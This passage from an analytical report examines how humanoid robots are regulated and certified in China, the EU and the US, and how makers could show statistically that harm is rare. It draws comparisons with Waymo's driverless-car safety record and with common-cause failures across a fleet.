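| Walking humanoid steered entirely by remote control in a factory | None that fits well | ISO 25785-1 excludes it |

ISO's draft for other industrial mobile robots, ISO 26058-1, excludes balancing machines because ISO 25785-1 is supposed to cover them. A maker that offers the same upper body on legs and on wheels would therefore have to follow different documents for the two versions. If one of its walking robots also carries parcels from the warehouse to customers' front doors, a different standard applies once the robot leaves the building.

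### Homes and public places

ISO 13482 is the closest thing to a safety standard for home humanoids. The current edition, ISO (2014), covers personal care robots and excludes toys, medical devices, and military or police robots. The revision widens the scope to service robots in personal and commercial use, which would include a robot in a hotel lobby. By June 2026, ISO had registered the final draft of the revision for formal approval.

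Jae-Seong Lee, a policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the revision avoids the hardest problems. In an interview for IEEE Spectrum, *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he argues that a robot and a person change each other's behaviour, so safety isn't a fixed property of the machine, and that the standard has no binding criteria for the hazards this creates. For example, an old man may learn to trust a robot and start leaning on it, and the robot may then step away to fetch his glasses. The introduction to the interview notes more broadly that the revision covers hazard identification and risk assessment but sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement.

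The complaint about test methods needs some qualification, because ISO has published a companion document of safety-related test methods for ISO 13482. But that document is guidance, and a maker can apply it without determining how steady a robot must be when somebody leans on it. The complaint about enforcement applies to every voluntary standard and is better directed at governments.

Lee also asks who decides what normal human behaviour is. Older adults are often the intended users of care robots, yet the groups writing the standard don't systematically include them. This seems like his best point, because a committee has to assume how fast people walk, how quickly they react and how willing they are to step aside. If it has no older members, it will probably base those assumptions on a fit adult.

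The broadest study of the missing rules is *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), which presents the findings of a group of more than 60 people convened by the engineering society IEEE. It covers classification, stability and human–robot interaction. Prather and Keller call stability the critical bottleneck because most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed or can't fall over. They want ASTM, another standards body, to lead on test methods, IEEE on performance measures and ISO on safety thresholds. If these bodies worked separately, makers could face conflicting requirements.

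The group proposes sorting all robots by what they can do, on several scales, rather than defining "humanoid". On its example scale for movement, a robot bolted to the floor is level 0, one that stays upright when switched off is level 1, one that must balance is level 2, one that steps is level 3, and one that can also grip handrails is level 4. This is more useful than a definition based on looks, because a test laboratory can tell from the level whether it needs to test for falls. The drawback is that a robot has a separate level on each scale. The group offers the levels only as examples for a future committee.

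The study's survey of uses is less convincing about homes. Its main risks for general-purpose home assistants are privacy and cybersecurity, overreliance, and poor performance in cluttered rooms, with no mention of physical injury. But the study also warns that a machine of more than 60 kilograms may collapse and trap pets, toddlers or elderly people. That warning is surely closer to the truth, and a committee that took its priorities from the list could address the wrong problem first.

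### China: many standards, few duties so far

China has moved faster than anyone else, but most of what it has produced doesn't bind makers yet. On 28 February 2026 a technical committee under the industry ministry presented a national standards system for humanoid robots and embodied AI. 24 Chasa's *КМГ* reports that more than 120 institutions, companies and users helped develop the system, which has six parts, from basic terms to safety and ethics. A standards system is largely a plan of which standards should exist, and in August the ministry was still consulting on a guideline to formulate at least 100 key ones by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Robot Today describes the system as a complete national standard that certifies a robot's intelligence on a five-level scale, but "complete" overstates how much is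 finished.

China's first six national standards for humanoid robots came out in October and take effect on 1 April 2027. Sina's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026) reports that five set technical requirements and one describes a platform for testing robots in simulation. The standards are recommended, according to RFID世界网's *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026), so a maker may ignore them unless a customer or a regulator requires it to follow them.

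Most of the published figures measure whether a robot can do useful work. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) lists several: grasping rigid objects with one arm at least 90% of the time and fragile or soft ones at least 85%, walking steadily at 1 metre per second on flat ground without a load, and updating the robot's data on its own joints and posture at least 200 times a second. None of these tests whether the robot avoids walking into people.

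The Chinese standards advise a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, which the newspaper calls a red line for safety. That is well below ordinary walking pace, but most humanoids would still exceed the contact limits in ISO 10218 if they hit someone at that speed. Under that standard's collision model, an 80-kilogram robot that walks into a person's chest at 0.5 metres per second produces about 410 newtons, and the limit is 280 even if the person can recoil. Only a robot lighter than about 18 kilograms would stay within it. The Chinese speed limit can therefore reduce the harm from a collision, but a heavy robot would have to slow down further before contact to meet the ISO limit.

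Binding standards may follow in China. On 2 December 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), a notice inviting comments from 3 to 9 December on plans for nine mandatory standards, including ones on electrical and mechanical safety. The best-publicised one, on ethics, would make robots identify themselves as robots for as long as they are on, bar them from encouraging emotional dependence and give each one a tamper-proof identifier, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). All nine are proposals to start projects, not finished standards, as unwire.hk's *中國擬訂人形機械人倫理標準 限制過度情感陪伴* (2026) notes. The plan allows 18 months for each, according to 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026), so none is likely to take effect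 before the middle of 2028. Chinese export controls will bind companies much sooner. From 29 December 2026, exporters will need a licence to ship certain legged robots abroad.

### Europe: one date fixed and another moving

The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to assess their machine's risks, meet essential safety requirements, keep a technical file and attach the CE mark. Manufacturers of most machinery do all this themselves, and the authorities can examine the file afterwards. So a CE mark on a humanoid doesn't by itself mean anyone outside the company has tested it.

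An outside assessor, called a notified body, must take part in assessing a short list of products. These include machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", but a robot that adjusts its own network while it works clearly qualifies. Most makers will probably train the network centrally and freeze it before deployment, and they could argue that it then doesn't evolve. The regulation's preamble weakens that argument because it justifies the stricter treatment partly by the systems' opacity and dependence on data, which frozen networks share.

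A maker can also try to avoid the outside check by keeping learned software out of the robot's safety functions. Agility's separate safety controller for Digit 5 is a design of this kind. But if a robot can stop safely only when a learned policy keeps it upright, it is hard to argue that the policy has no safety function.

The regulation also requires that the control systems of machines with some autonomy not make them act beyond their "defined task and movement space", and that it be possible to correct the machines at all times. Their software-based safety systems must record data on safety-related decisions. The task is easy to define for a robot that moves crates between two conveyors, but the maker of a robot sold to do whatever a household asks will be tempted to define its task so broadly that the requirement excludes nothing.

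The regulation may not apply to home robots at all, because it excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. A maker might claim that its humanoid is such an appliance, like a robot vacuum cleaner. The low-voltage and radio rules also require safety, but lawmakers didn't write them with walking machines in mind. A humanoid can fall on its owner, so it would be odd to treat it as an appliance, and the authorities should decide whether the regulation covers it before sales begin.

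European makers will also have to work for a while without a dedicated standard. A maker that follows a standard listed as harmonised in the EU's official journal is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* shows that standards bodies plan to adopt ISO 25785-1 as a European standard. But the regulation starts to apply about sixteen months before the standard's target publication date. Agility, which wants a CE mark for Digit 5 before then, will probably have to use general standards on risk assessment and control systems to show that the robot complies.

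The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, including risk management, human oversight and rules on training data. Robot Today expects humanoids to count as high-risk because they work in areas such as employment or care. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, AI qualifies more directly if it serves as a safety component of a product for which EU law already requires an outside assessment. The duties for such systems were originally set to apply from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028, so makers should treat 2027 as the earliest date.

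### The United States: duties without prior approval

American law doesn't require anyone to approve a humanoid before it is sold or put to work. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 puts the main duty at work on employers, who must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA, which enforces the Act, has general rules on matters such as machine guards but no standard specifically for robots. Its inspectors often arrive after a complaint or an injury. Employers must report a worker's death within eight hours and a hospital admission within 24.

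Voluntary standards still matter because they help show that a hazard is recognised and can be remedied. The American version of ISO 10218 appeared in October 2025. Robot Today also describes a technical report, R15.108, that gives makers a method for analysing the hazards of legged and balancing robots until ISO 25785-1 is ready. An employer that ignored such a document would find it hard to claim that nobody knew of the danger if a robot then fell on someone.

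The Consumer Product Safety Act requires makers, importers and sellers of home robots to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information suggesting that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury. The Commission can then seek a recall. This process may work less well for humanoids than for toasters, which fail in familiar ways, because a humanoid's defect may go undiscovered until it injures someone.

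| Who | Must do what | From when | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of machinery sold in the EU | Assess risks, meet safety requirements, attach the CE mark | 20 January 2027 under the new regulation | Usually the maker, and authorities afterwards |
| The same, if self-evolving AI ensures a safety function | Also obtain an outside assessment | 20 January 2027 | A notified body |
| Supplier of high-risk AI built into a product in the EU | Manage risks, allow human oversight, document training data | August 2027 at the earliest | Mostly the body that assesses the product |
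| US employer | Remove recognised serious hazards | Already in force | OSHA |
| US maker, importer or seller of a home robot | Report dangerous defects within 24 hours | Already in force | Consumer Product Safety Commission |
| Chinese maker | Nothing compulsory under the six recommended standards | They take effect on 1 April 2027 | Customers and test laboratories |
| Chinese maker | Meet nine mandatory standards, if the ministry goes ahead | Probably not before mid-2028 | Not yet settled |

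A maker could comply with everything in this table that is now in force and still sell a walking robot that no outside body had tested for falls.

### A new policy overnight

A certified humanoid that carries boxes in a warehouse might receive a new learned policy that lets it walk faster over uneven floors and pick up tools. Its body and serial number would stay the same, but its abilities would change, which raises the question of whether its certification still applies.

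Taken literally, a certificate for the whole robot no longer describes it after the update, because the assessor examined a configuration that included the old policy. A certificate that covers only a separate safety controller is still accurate if the update didn't change that controller, but it may be less useful. Suppose the new gait needs 1.5 seconds to stop where the old one needed 1.1. A person walking at the usual 1.6 metres per second covers another 64 centimetres in the extra 0.4 seconds, so the light curtain is now too close to the robot, even though it and the controller work as before.

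ISO 10218 leads to a similar answer. Under it, safety is a property of the application, so picking up tools is a new application that someone has to assess. Robot Today notes that under the American system this falls mainly on the integrator, the firm that installs the robot for a particular job. But an integrator that finished its work a year ago may not know about the update.

Under the EU Machinery Regulation, a "substantial modification" is a change that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require certain new protective measures. The definition expressly includes digital changes. Whoever makes such a modification takes on the duties of a manufacturer and must repeat the conformity assessment. A warehouse operator that loads its own policy onto a humanoid could therefore become the robot's legal manufacturer.

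A maker that sends the update itself will argue that it had always planned to send updates. This argument is sound if the maker's original risk assessment covered faster walking and the use of tools. A sentence in the file saying that the robot will improve over time is not enough, since nobody can assess the risk of an unspecified improvement. If a notified body has approved the system, the maker must also tell it about changes that may affect conformity, and the body decides whether they need further approval. The regulation requires a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload, so an investigator should at least be able to find out which version was running.

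The AI Act deals with learning systems more explicitly. A substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new assessment, but changes that the supplier specified in advance and included in the first assessment don't count as substantial. American regulators similarly let makers of medical devices get a plan for future software changes approved beforehand. This approach would suit humanoids quite well. The plan could fix the top speed, the permitted tools and the longest acceptable stopping time. The maker could then change the robot's policy as often as it liked within those limits, provided it repeated the tests that depend on the policy.

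Chinese rules may take a different approach. According to Robot Today, a robot's intelligence grade belongs to the machine and stays with it from one job to the next. That works for a product that doesn't change, but a grade awarded to one version of a robot's control policy is poor evidence about a later version. The proposed tamper-proof identifier would help an investigator find the robot, but it would need to be linked to a record of software versions to show what had changed.

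After a policy update, a robot should probably keep only the parts of its certification whose evidence didn't depend on the old policy. Those probably include the parts covering the battery and the emergency-stop circuit. Stopping distance and behaviour in a fall have to be tested again, and the robot shouldn't pick up tools near people until someone has assessed that job. Makers will object that retesting every update is slow. It may also delay an urgent fix for a known danger, so a rule could let a maker immediately release any change that only makes the robot slower or more cautious. The maker would still have to check that the change works as intended, since a robot that brakes harder may fall more often.

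### Do early standards protect people or freeze designs?

Supporters of early standards mainly cite how fast the industry is moving. Aaron Prather, who led the IEEE group, said in 2024 that standards bodies no longer had time to wait until a robot reached the market, as they once did (ANSI's *IEEE announces study group to focus on humanoid robots standards needs* (2024)). E Lei, whose Beijing innovation centre led the drafting of the Chinese standard on movement, says that older industries began mass production before setting standards, and that early guidance can steer companies towards safety without dictating how they build their robots. He describes the standard's figures as minimum requirements rather than upper limits. His centre also builds humanoids, so it benefits if others adopt its idea of the minimum.

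The lack of standards evidently didn't stop companies from putting humanoids in front of crowds. Makers shipped tens of thousands in 2026, although Oitzman (2025), in *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*, had expected that companies couldn't deploy them in volume before 2027 at the earliest, and that the two or three years of standards work would reduce the pressure to rush. He had shared workplaces in mind, however, and many of the robots shipped in 2026 went to shows and laboratories instead.

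One risk of setting numerical limits early is that they remain in force after the reasons for them no longer apply. Lee warns that safety assumptions can become fixed before users have had a chance to question them. ISO's contact limits, for example, are largely preliminary, yet the 2025 revision left them unchanged. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, but the revision of ISO 13482 has taken more than a decade, while a humanoid may get a new control policy every month.

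How much a standard might obstruct later designs depends on what it specifies. A rule that a robot must update its joint data 200 times a second assumes a particular way of controlling the robot. E Lei says that humanoids with slower updates can hardly move. If so, the rule protects nobody today and could still obstruct a slow-moving design later. A shared method for measuring how far a robot travels before it stops, or how often it falls when bumped, assumes much less. Makers of quite different robots can use it, and buyers can compare the results.

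So the case for early standards is strongest for test methods and for publishing the results. Binding limits are harder to choose well while designs are changing, but if a government waits for the ideal limit, each maker sets its own in the meantime. The government could instead set a cautious provisional limit for robots among the public, with an expiry date, and require the industry to produce evidence if it wants a looser one.

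## How much evidence shows that harm is rare

A maker that wants a looser limit would have to show how rarely its robots hurt people, and for a large fleet the rate has to be extremely low. A million robots that each work 5,000 hours a year, or about 14 hours a day, work five billion hours a year in total. Across that fleet, a safety function would fail dangerously 50 to 500 times a year even at PL e, and up to 5,000 times a year at PL d.

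### From a failed safety function to an injury

The share of these failures that hurt someone depends on how often people come near the robot and how long the fault goes unnoticed. Suppose a warehouse robot's person detector fails and nobody notices until the next self-test, four hours later. If someone steps into the robot's path once every 40 hours, and one in five of these encounters would cause an injury, about one failure in 50 hurts somebody. Five hundred failures a year would then cause about ten injuries. In a kitchen where someone crosses the robot's path every ten minutes, almost every failure would injure someone before the self-test.

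Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, calculated the two steps separately for a robot arm that relies on learned perception. Their system uses cameras to predict where each of a person's joints could be until the robot has stopped, and the arm may move only where it can't touch any of those places. The system repeats this check 900,000 times an hour. They estimated that up to 1.3% of the predictions miss at least one joint, which would be nearly 12,000 an hour. But when they replayed the failed predictions in 265 billion simulated placements of a person around the arm, only four led to contact. They concluded with 99.999% confidence that dangerous failures happen less than 0.95 times per million hours, just inside the limit for PL d.

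That figure assumes the person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes an hour. A robot that helps people dress would be close to them 26 times as long. If the risk grows in proportion, the robot would fail dangerously about once in 40,000 hours, which is only PL a. The test recordings also show a single person, so the 99.999% doesn't account for differences in how people move. Thumm and colleagues call the result necessary but not sufficient for PL d, partly because their system has no second channel to take over if the first one fails.

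A robot can also plan for failures it can't prevent. *Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) scores a household robot's plans by how likely a failure is to affect a person, pet or object and how bad the result would be. With such a score, a robot carrying hot soup might take a longer route to avoid a sleeping dog.

### The rule of three

Suppose injuries happen independently of each other at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is then

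P(none) = e^(−λn)

If injuries occur at a rate of λ per hour, the probability of none in n hours falls to 5% when λn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. So if a fleet has worked n hours without an injury, any rate above 3/n would have made that result less than 5% likely. Statisticians then say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n, and they call this the rule of three.

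| Rate to rule out | Events a year in a fleet of a million | Event-free hours needed | Time for 500 robots | Time for 20,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million hours | 5,000 | 3 million | 14 months | 11 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 500 | 30 million | 12 years | Under 4 months |
| 1 in 100 million hours | 50 | 300 million | 120 years | 3 years |

Makers have published far fewer hours than this. Even if nobody was hurt in the 65,000 hours that Agility reports for its robots, the rule only shows that injuries happen less than once in about 22,000 hours, and those robots worked behind barriers.

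Car makers met the same problem a decade ago. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a RAND Corporation calculation that a driverless car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it kills no more than 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the same distance. In the RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive that far, so test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release.

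The rule also assumes that no harmful events occur. One event raises the required 30 million hours to about 47 million, and two raise it to 63 million. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) likewise finds that each additional failure requires significantly more testing. It also examines what happens when tests aren't independent, as is likely with robots. Twenty thousand humanoids that carry the same crates through nearly identical warehouses provide much less evidence than the same number of independent hours would, because most of them never encounter anything new.

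If the robots' true injury rate is exactly at the limit, the fleet will injure about three people on average during the hours needed to rule that rate out. A start-up with 500 robots can't produce this evidence before it expands, and if it expands first, it will be testing the robots on its customers and their families.

Expanding a fleet gradually limits the damage. If the maker knows nothing else about the rate of harmful events, a fleet that has run for n hours without one has roughly an n/(n + m) chance of running for the next m hours without one. After a million hours without a harmful event, the chance is 91% for the next 100,000 hours but 50% for the next million. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a more cautious version of this idea, called confidence bootstrapping, in which each stage of deployment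 depends on a conservative prediction for a limited period ahead. The people exposed first still face the greatest risk, so they should be trained staff who have agreed to it.

### When the software changes

These calculations all assume that the robot stays the same throughout. Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* lists "wildly favorable assumptions" behind such calculations for cars, including that a software update never creates a new defect.

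In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave a learned policy extra training for situations in which it was likely to fail, then tested the old and new versions on the same 1,000 simulated tasks. The new version succeeded at 19 tasks that the old one had failed, but failed at eight that the old one had completed. An update can therefore make a robot better overall but more dangerous in a particular kitchen.

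If the count restarts with every update, frequent updates leave little time to gather evidence. A fleet of 20,000 robots works about 8.3 million hours a month. With monthly updates, even a record with no harm could only show that each version causes harm less than once in 2.8 million hours.

Discarding all the old evidence seems too strict when an update changes only the colour of a status light. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes that when driverless cars move to a new area, assessors count the old evidence at a reduced weight if they have good reason to believe that the new conditions are no worse. If the same method were applied very simply to a robot update, a weight of one half would make 20 million old hours count as 10 million. Someone would still have to justify the weight, and as with certification, it should be lower the more the evidence depended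 on the old policy.

### What simulation can add

A computer can simulate thousands of robots at once without endangering anyone, but the results are useful only if they predict what real robots do. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), Badithela, Snyder and colleagues measured how many real trials simulation can replace. They had a robot arm pick up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and repeated the same trials in simulation. They then corrected the results of many more simulated trials using the average difference between the real and simulated scores.

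When the real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by about a quarter. In another experiment, with four starting positions for the object, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was about a fifth. Without the hardest position, the correlation fell to −0.05 and simulation saved no trials. The simulation apparently predicted that the hard position would cause trouble, but it did not help predict which objects the arm would drop from the easier positions. This is discouraging for safety evidence, because a robot that is ready for sale should rarely fail, and many of its remaining failures will probably happen in situations that look easy.

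The estimates are also far too imprecise to support a safety claim. With 60 real trials and 700 simulated ones, the confidence interval for the arm's average score was 16 percentage points wide, compared with 19 for the real trials alone. Adding more simulated trials hardly narrows the interval, because the small number of real trials limits how well researchers can correct the simulated results. Badithela and colleagues note that most studies of robot policies use only 20 to 40 real trials. Even 40 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 7%.

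Mestres and Gabbita (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, moved a control policy from simulation to a real Unitree G1 humanoid without retraining. Their method trains the policy to respect a safety limit, such as a maximum probability of collision. They prove that, with high probability, violations during training stay below a bound with two parts. More simulated runs shrink the first part but not the second, which comes from bias in the estimates used for training. The proof is an advance for training, but it doesn't establish how often the G1 would break the limit on a floor that behaves differently from the simulated one.

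### Searching for rare failures

As a robot improves, it takes more random tests to find a failure. When He and colleagues simulated a four-legged Unitree Go2 on uneven ground, the original policy failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs, or about once every 2,800 runs. They therefore trained a small network to recognise risky situations and tested those more often.

Choosing hard cases makes the measured failure rate higher than the rate in normal use, so testers have to correct for it. If a kind of terrain makes up one run in 1,000 in normal use but half of the test runs, each failure on it counts as 1/500 of a failure. Sun and colleagues used a related sampling method to find cases where a humanoid's stop ends in a fall.

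He and colleagues also used the risky situations for training, which reduced the simulated Go2's failures to about 1.5 in 10,000 runs. For a real robot arm picking up bananas, the estimated failure rate fell from 11.15% to 3.72%. But the 50 real trials were weighted so unequally that they gave only as much information as about 12 ordinary ones. He and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates are imprecise and that their results are not a safety certification for use around people.

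The correction works only if testers know how common each situation is in normal use. A warehouse operator can count how often people cross an aisle, but nobody has comparable figures for toddlers hiding behind curtains. The search also covers only the situations someone has included, so it can miss a danger nobody imagined.

### Near misses and component data

Near misses are more common than injuries, so a small fleet can count them sooner. If a robot has 1,000 near misses for every injury, a maker could aim to show a near-miss rate below one in 10,000 hours instead of an injury rate below one in 10 million. That would take 30,000 hours without a near miss. This method is weak because nobody can measure the ratio without observing injuries, and an update may change it. For example, a robot that learns to stop earlier for adults will have fewer near misses even if it still doesn't recognise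 a crawling baby. Near misses are most useful for finding faults to fix, and a sudden increase after an update is a good reason to withdraw the update.

Component data are much stronger evidence where they apply. Siemens' published figures for the detection and evaluation parts of an emergency stop add up to about six dangerous failures per billion hours. Demonstrating that rate by the rule of three would take about 500 million hours without a dangerous failure, so engineers calculate it from the known failure rates of the parts, which they can't do for a neural network's mistakes.

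### Safety cases

None of these methods is enough alone, so engineers combine them in a safety case, a structured argument for why the evidence supports claims about safety. Test reports without that argument are not a safety case. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, stresses that outsiders must be able to audit the argument and that it holds only in a given context.

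In a safety case for a walking robot in a closed warehouse, the maker might claim that the robot injures someone less than once in 10 million hours. The maker could divide this into smaller claims, for example that the robot detects people in time and that nobody is within reach if it falls. The evidence would be measured stopping distances and detection tests. A warrant is an assumption that connects the evidence to a claim, for example that people in the tests moved like ordinary workers. A defeater is a fact that could undo a claim, for example that the night shift kneels behind pallets to replace labels and nobody tested for this.

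*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses these terms in a worked example about an AI coding agent at a robot company called RobotCorp. The paper argues that once RobotCorp has built certain controls and collected the evidence, it could make a case that the agent is safe to deploy. The example doesn't argue that the agent is already safe, but managers can use it to decide whether to fund that work. It would help if humanoid makers published cases like this, because readers would then know which evidence is still missing.

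A safety case depends on people looking hard for defeaters, and the maker has a reason not to. It is also expensive to maintain. In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) note that producing the evidence by hand is laborious and error-prone, and that the evidence is hard to keep consistent as a system changes. They automate part of the work by turning written requirements into precise statements that software tools can check against a model of the robot's control software. This suits a stop controller with explicit rules much better than a learned policy, which has no such written rules.

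### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless taxis have the best operating record of any robots that operate among the public. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

Federal rules require operators of driverless cars to report crashes, so Waymo can't simply leave out unfavorable ones. It counts crashes regardless of fault. For human drivers, it uses police records from the same counties, excludes freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

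In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) checked the comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. They read the descriptions of the driverless crashes and counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They left the human figures unchanged.

| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
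| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, through June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Main measure | Crashes with a reported injury | Crashes worth reporting to the police |
| Waymo's rate per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human rate per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Reduction | 82% | 68%, and 81% for injury crashes |

The two methods have different weaknesses but give similar results for injuries, so the finding is hard to dismiss as an artefact of Waymo's choices. But the size of the reduction depends heavily on the baseline. In San Francisco, Waymo calculates a 90% reduction in injury crashes, while *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the IIHS's own summary, reports 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. The two figures cover different kinds of crash, and the IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across a wider region that includes Oakland, where Waymo's cars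 didn't operate.

The average human driver is also a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. In a report, Impact NYC compared Waymo with New York's for-hire drivers instead and concluded that Waymo had a higher rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, calls that conclusion wrong. Waymo says that no public data allow a comparison with professional drivers across a wide range of crashes.

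Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crash in the 50 million miles they studied, but human drivers would have had only about one over that distance. In *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* (The New Republic), Koopman estimates that Waymo needs a billion miles before anyone knows its effect on deaths, and adds that most of its data come from places with good driving conditions. Waymo agrees that it doesn't have enough miles yet.

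About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes the IIHS counted were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. This benefits the public, but it is little evidence of how well the cars drive. Waymo also combines the miles of all its software versions, so the 82% doesn't describe the version on the road today. The company uses a safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough, and crash statistics to check that decision afterwards.

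Waymo's figures also show that minor harm can be a poor guide to serious harm. About one in 18 injury crashes was serious among human drivers, compared with about one in 60 among Waymo's cars. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted about three times as many serious crashes as occurred. For a robot that often brushes past people harmlessly but sometimes falls on them, a similar estimate could be too low.

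### What a humanoid fleet lacks

Waymo's safety record would not be good enough for a million humanoids. At an average speed of 15 to 20 miles an hour, its cars have an injury crash about once every 75,000 to 100,000 hours of driving. A million robots with that rate, each working 5,000 hours a year, would be involved in at least 50,000 injuries a year. The comparison shows how much lower the hourly rate for humanoids would have to be, but it isn't a forecast, because roads are dangerous and other drivers cause many of the crashes.

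Cars also have a natural unit of exposure, the mile. A humanoid's hours of operation may include standing on a charger, stacking boxes behind a barrier or lifting someone out of bed, and a maker could lower its injury rate per hour by leaving idle robots switched on. Hours with a person within reach would be a better unit, though a robot that fails to detect people would undercount those hours. For handovers or lifting patients, the number of attempts would be a better unit than hours.

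There is no ready-made human baseline for comparison. Police records show how often drivers crash, but nobody records how often people do household tasks safely, such as carrying soup past a child without spilling it. Workplace injury figures are a poor substitute because they include workers who strain their own backs, while a humanoid maker needs to know how often workers hurt other people. The right comparison also depends on the job. A robot that replaces a trained nurse should have to do better than one that replaces a tired relative, and a robot martial-arts show in a theme park may have to be compared with having no show.

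The largest gap is in reporting. US employers and sellers must report some serious injuries and dangerous defects, but no rule requires humanoid makers to report every contact with a person and the hours their robots worked. Even for driverless cars, companies must report crashes but not mileage, so the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. IIHS president David Harkey says the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

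Teoh and colleagues want operators of driverless cars to report their mileage by month, place and type of operation. A similar rule for humanoids could require reports of hours spent near people, the software version, whether a person was steering remotely, and every injury, fall and unintended contact. Makers may object that publishing this data would help their rivals and frighten customers. They could give the full data to a regulator and publish only the rates. Large customers could also demand the same figures in their leases, even without a law.

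## Faults, updates and commands shared by a whole fleet

Even complete reports of hours and injuries can mislead if robots tend to fail together. A maker that argues its fleet is safe because each robot is safe assumes that a single robot rarely causes harm, that the fleet's harm is the sum of the harm its robots cause, and that the robots fail independently, so no day is much worse than the average.

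Suppose the maker has shown that each robot has only a 1 in 10,000 chance a day of a harmful malfunction. In the long run, 100,000 such robots will average ten harmful malfunctions a day, whether or not the malfunctions are connected. But the malfunctions are not independent, because the robots share software, servers, parts and managers. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes several supposedly independent machines fail together.

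Two hypothetical fleets each have 100,000 robots. In the first, each robot has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful malfunction each day. In the second, a shared fault makes every robot malfunction harmfully on one day in 10,000, and no robot malfunctions on any other day.

| Harmful malfunctions | Independent faults | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average per day | 10 | 10 |
| On most days | Between 5 and 15 | None |
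| Worst day to expect in 27 years | About 24 | 100,000 |
| Chance of ten years with none | Practically zero | 69% |

Hospitals and repair crews can prepare for 24 malfunctions on a bad day. If all 100,000 robots malfunctioned at once and one in 50 injured somebody, 2,000 people would need help on the same day.

The fleet with the shared fault will also probably look safer for years. After a month without harm, its maker could have three million robot-days of data and use the rule of three to put the rate of harm below one per million robot-days. The true rate is a hundred times higher. The rule requires independent trials, and a month provides only 30 of them, one per day, for a fault that strikes every robot at once. A month without harm therefore rules out only a shared fault that strikes more often than about one day in ten.

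Identical spare robots don't protect a fleet against a fault that disables every robot at once. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) calculates the effect of such a fault on repair robots in space. If the robots fail independently, enough of them are working 99.95% of the time. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault that disables them all cuts this to about 99.85%, and adding identical spares can't raise it above 99.9%.

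### What the robots share

The learned policy is the most obvious part that a fleet shares. In Phoenix in late 2023, a Waymo car hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both cars had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move, according to CNN's *Waymo recalls software after two self-driving cars hit the same truck* (2024). Two copies of one program can easily make the same unusual mistake within minutes of each other, which would be unlikely with two human drivers.

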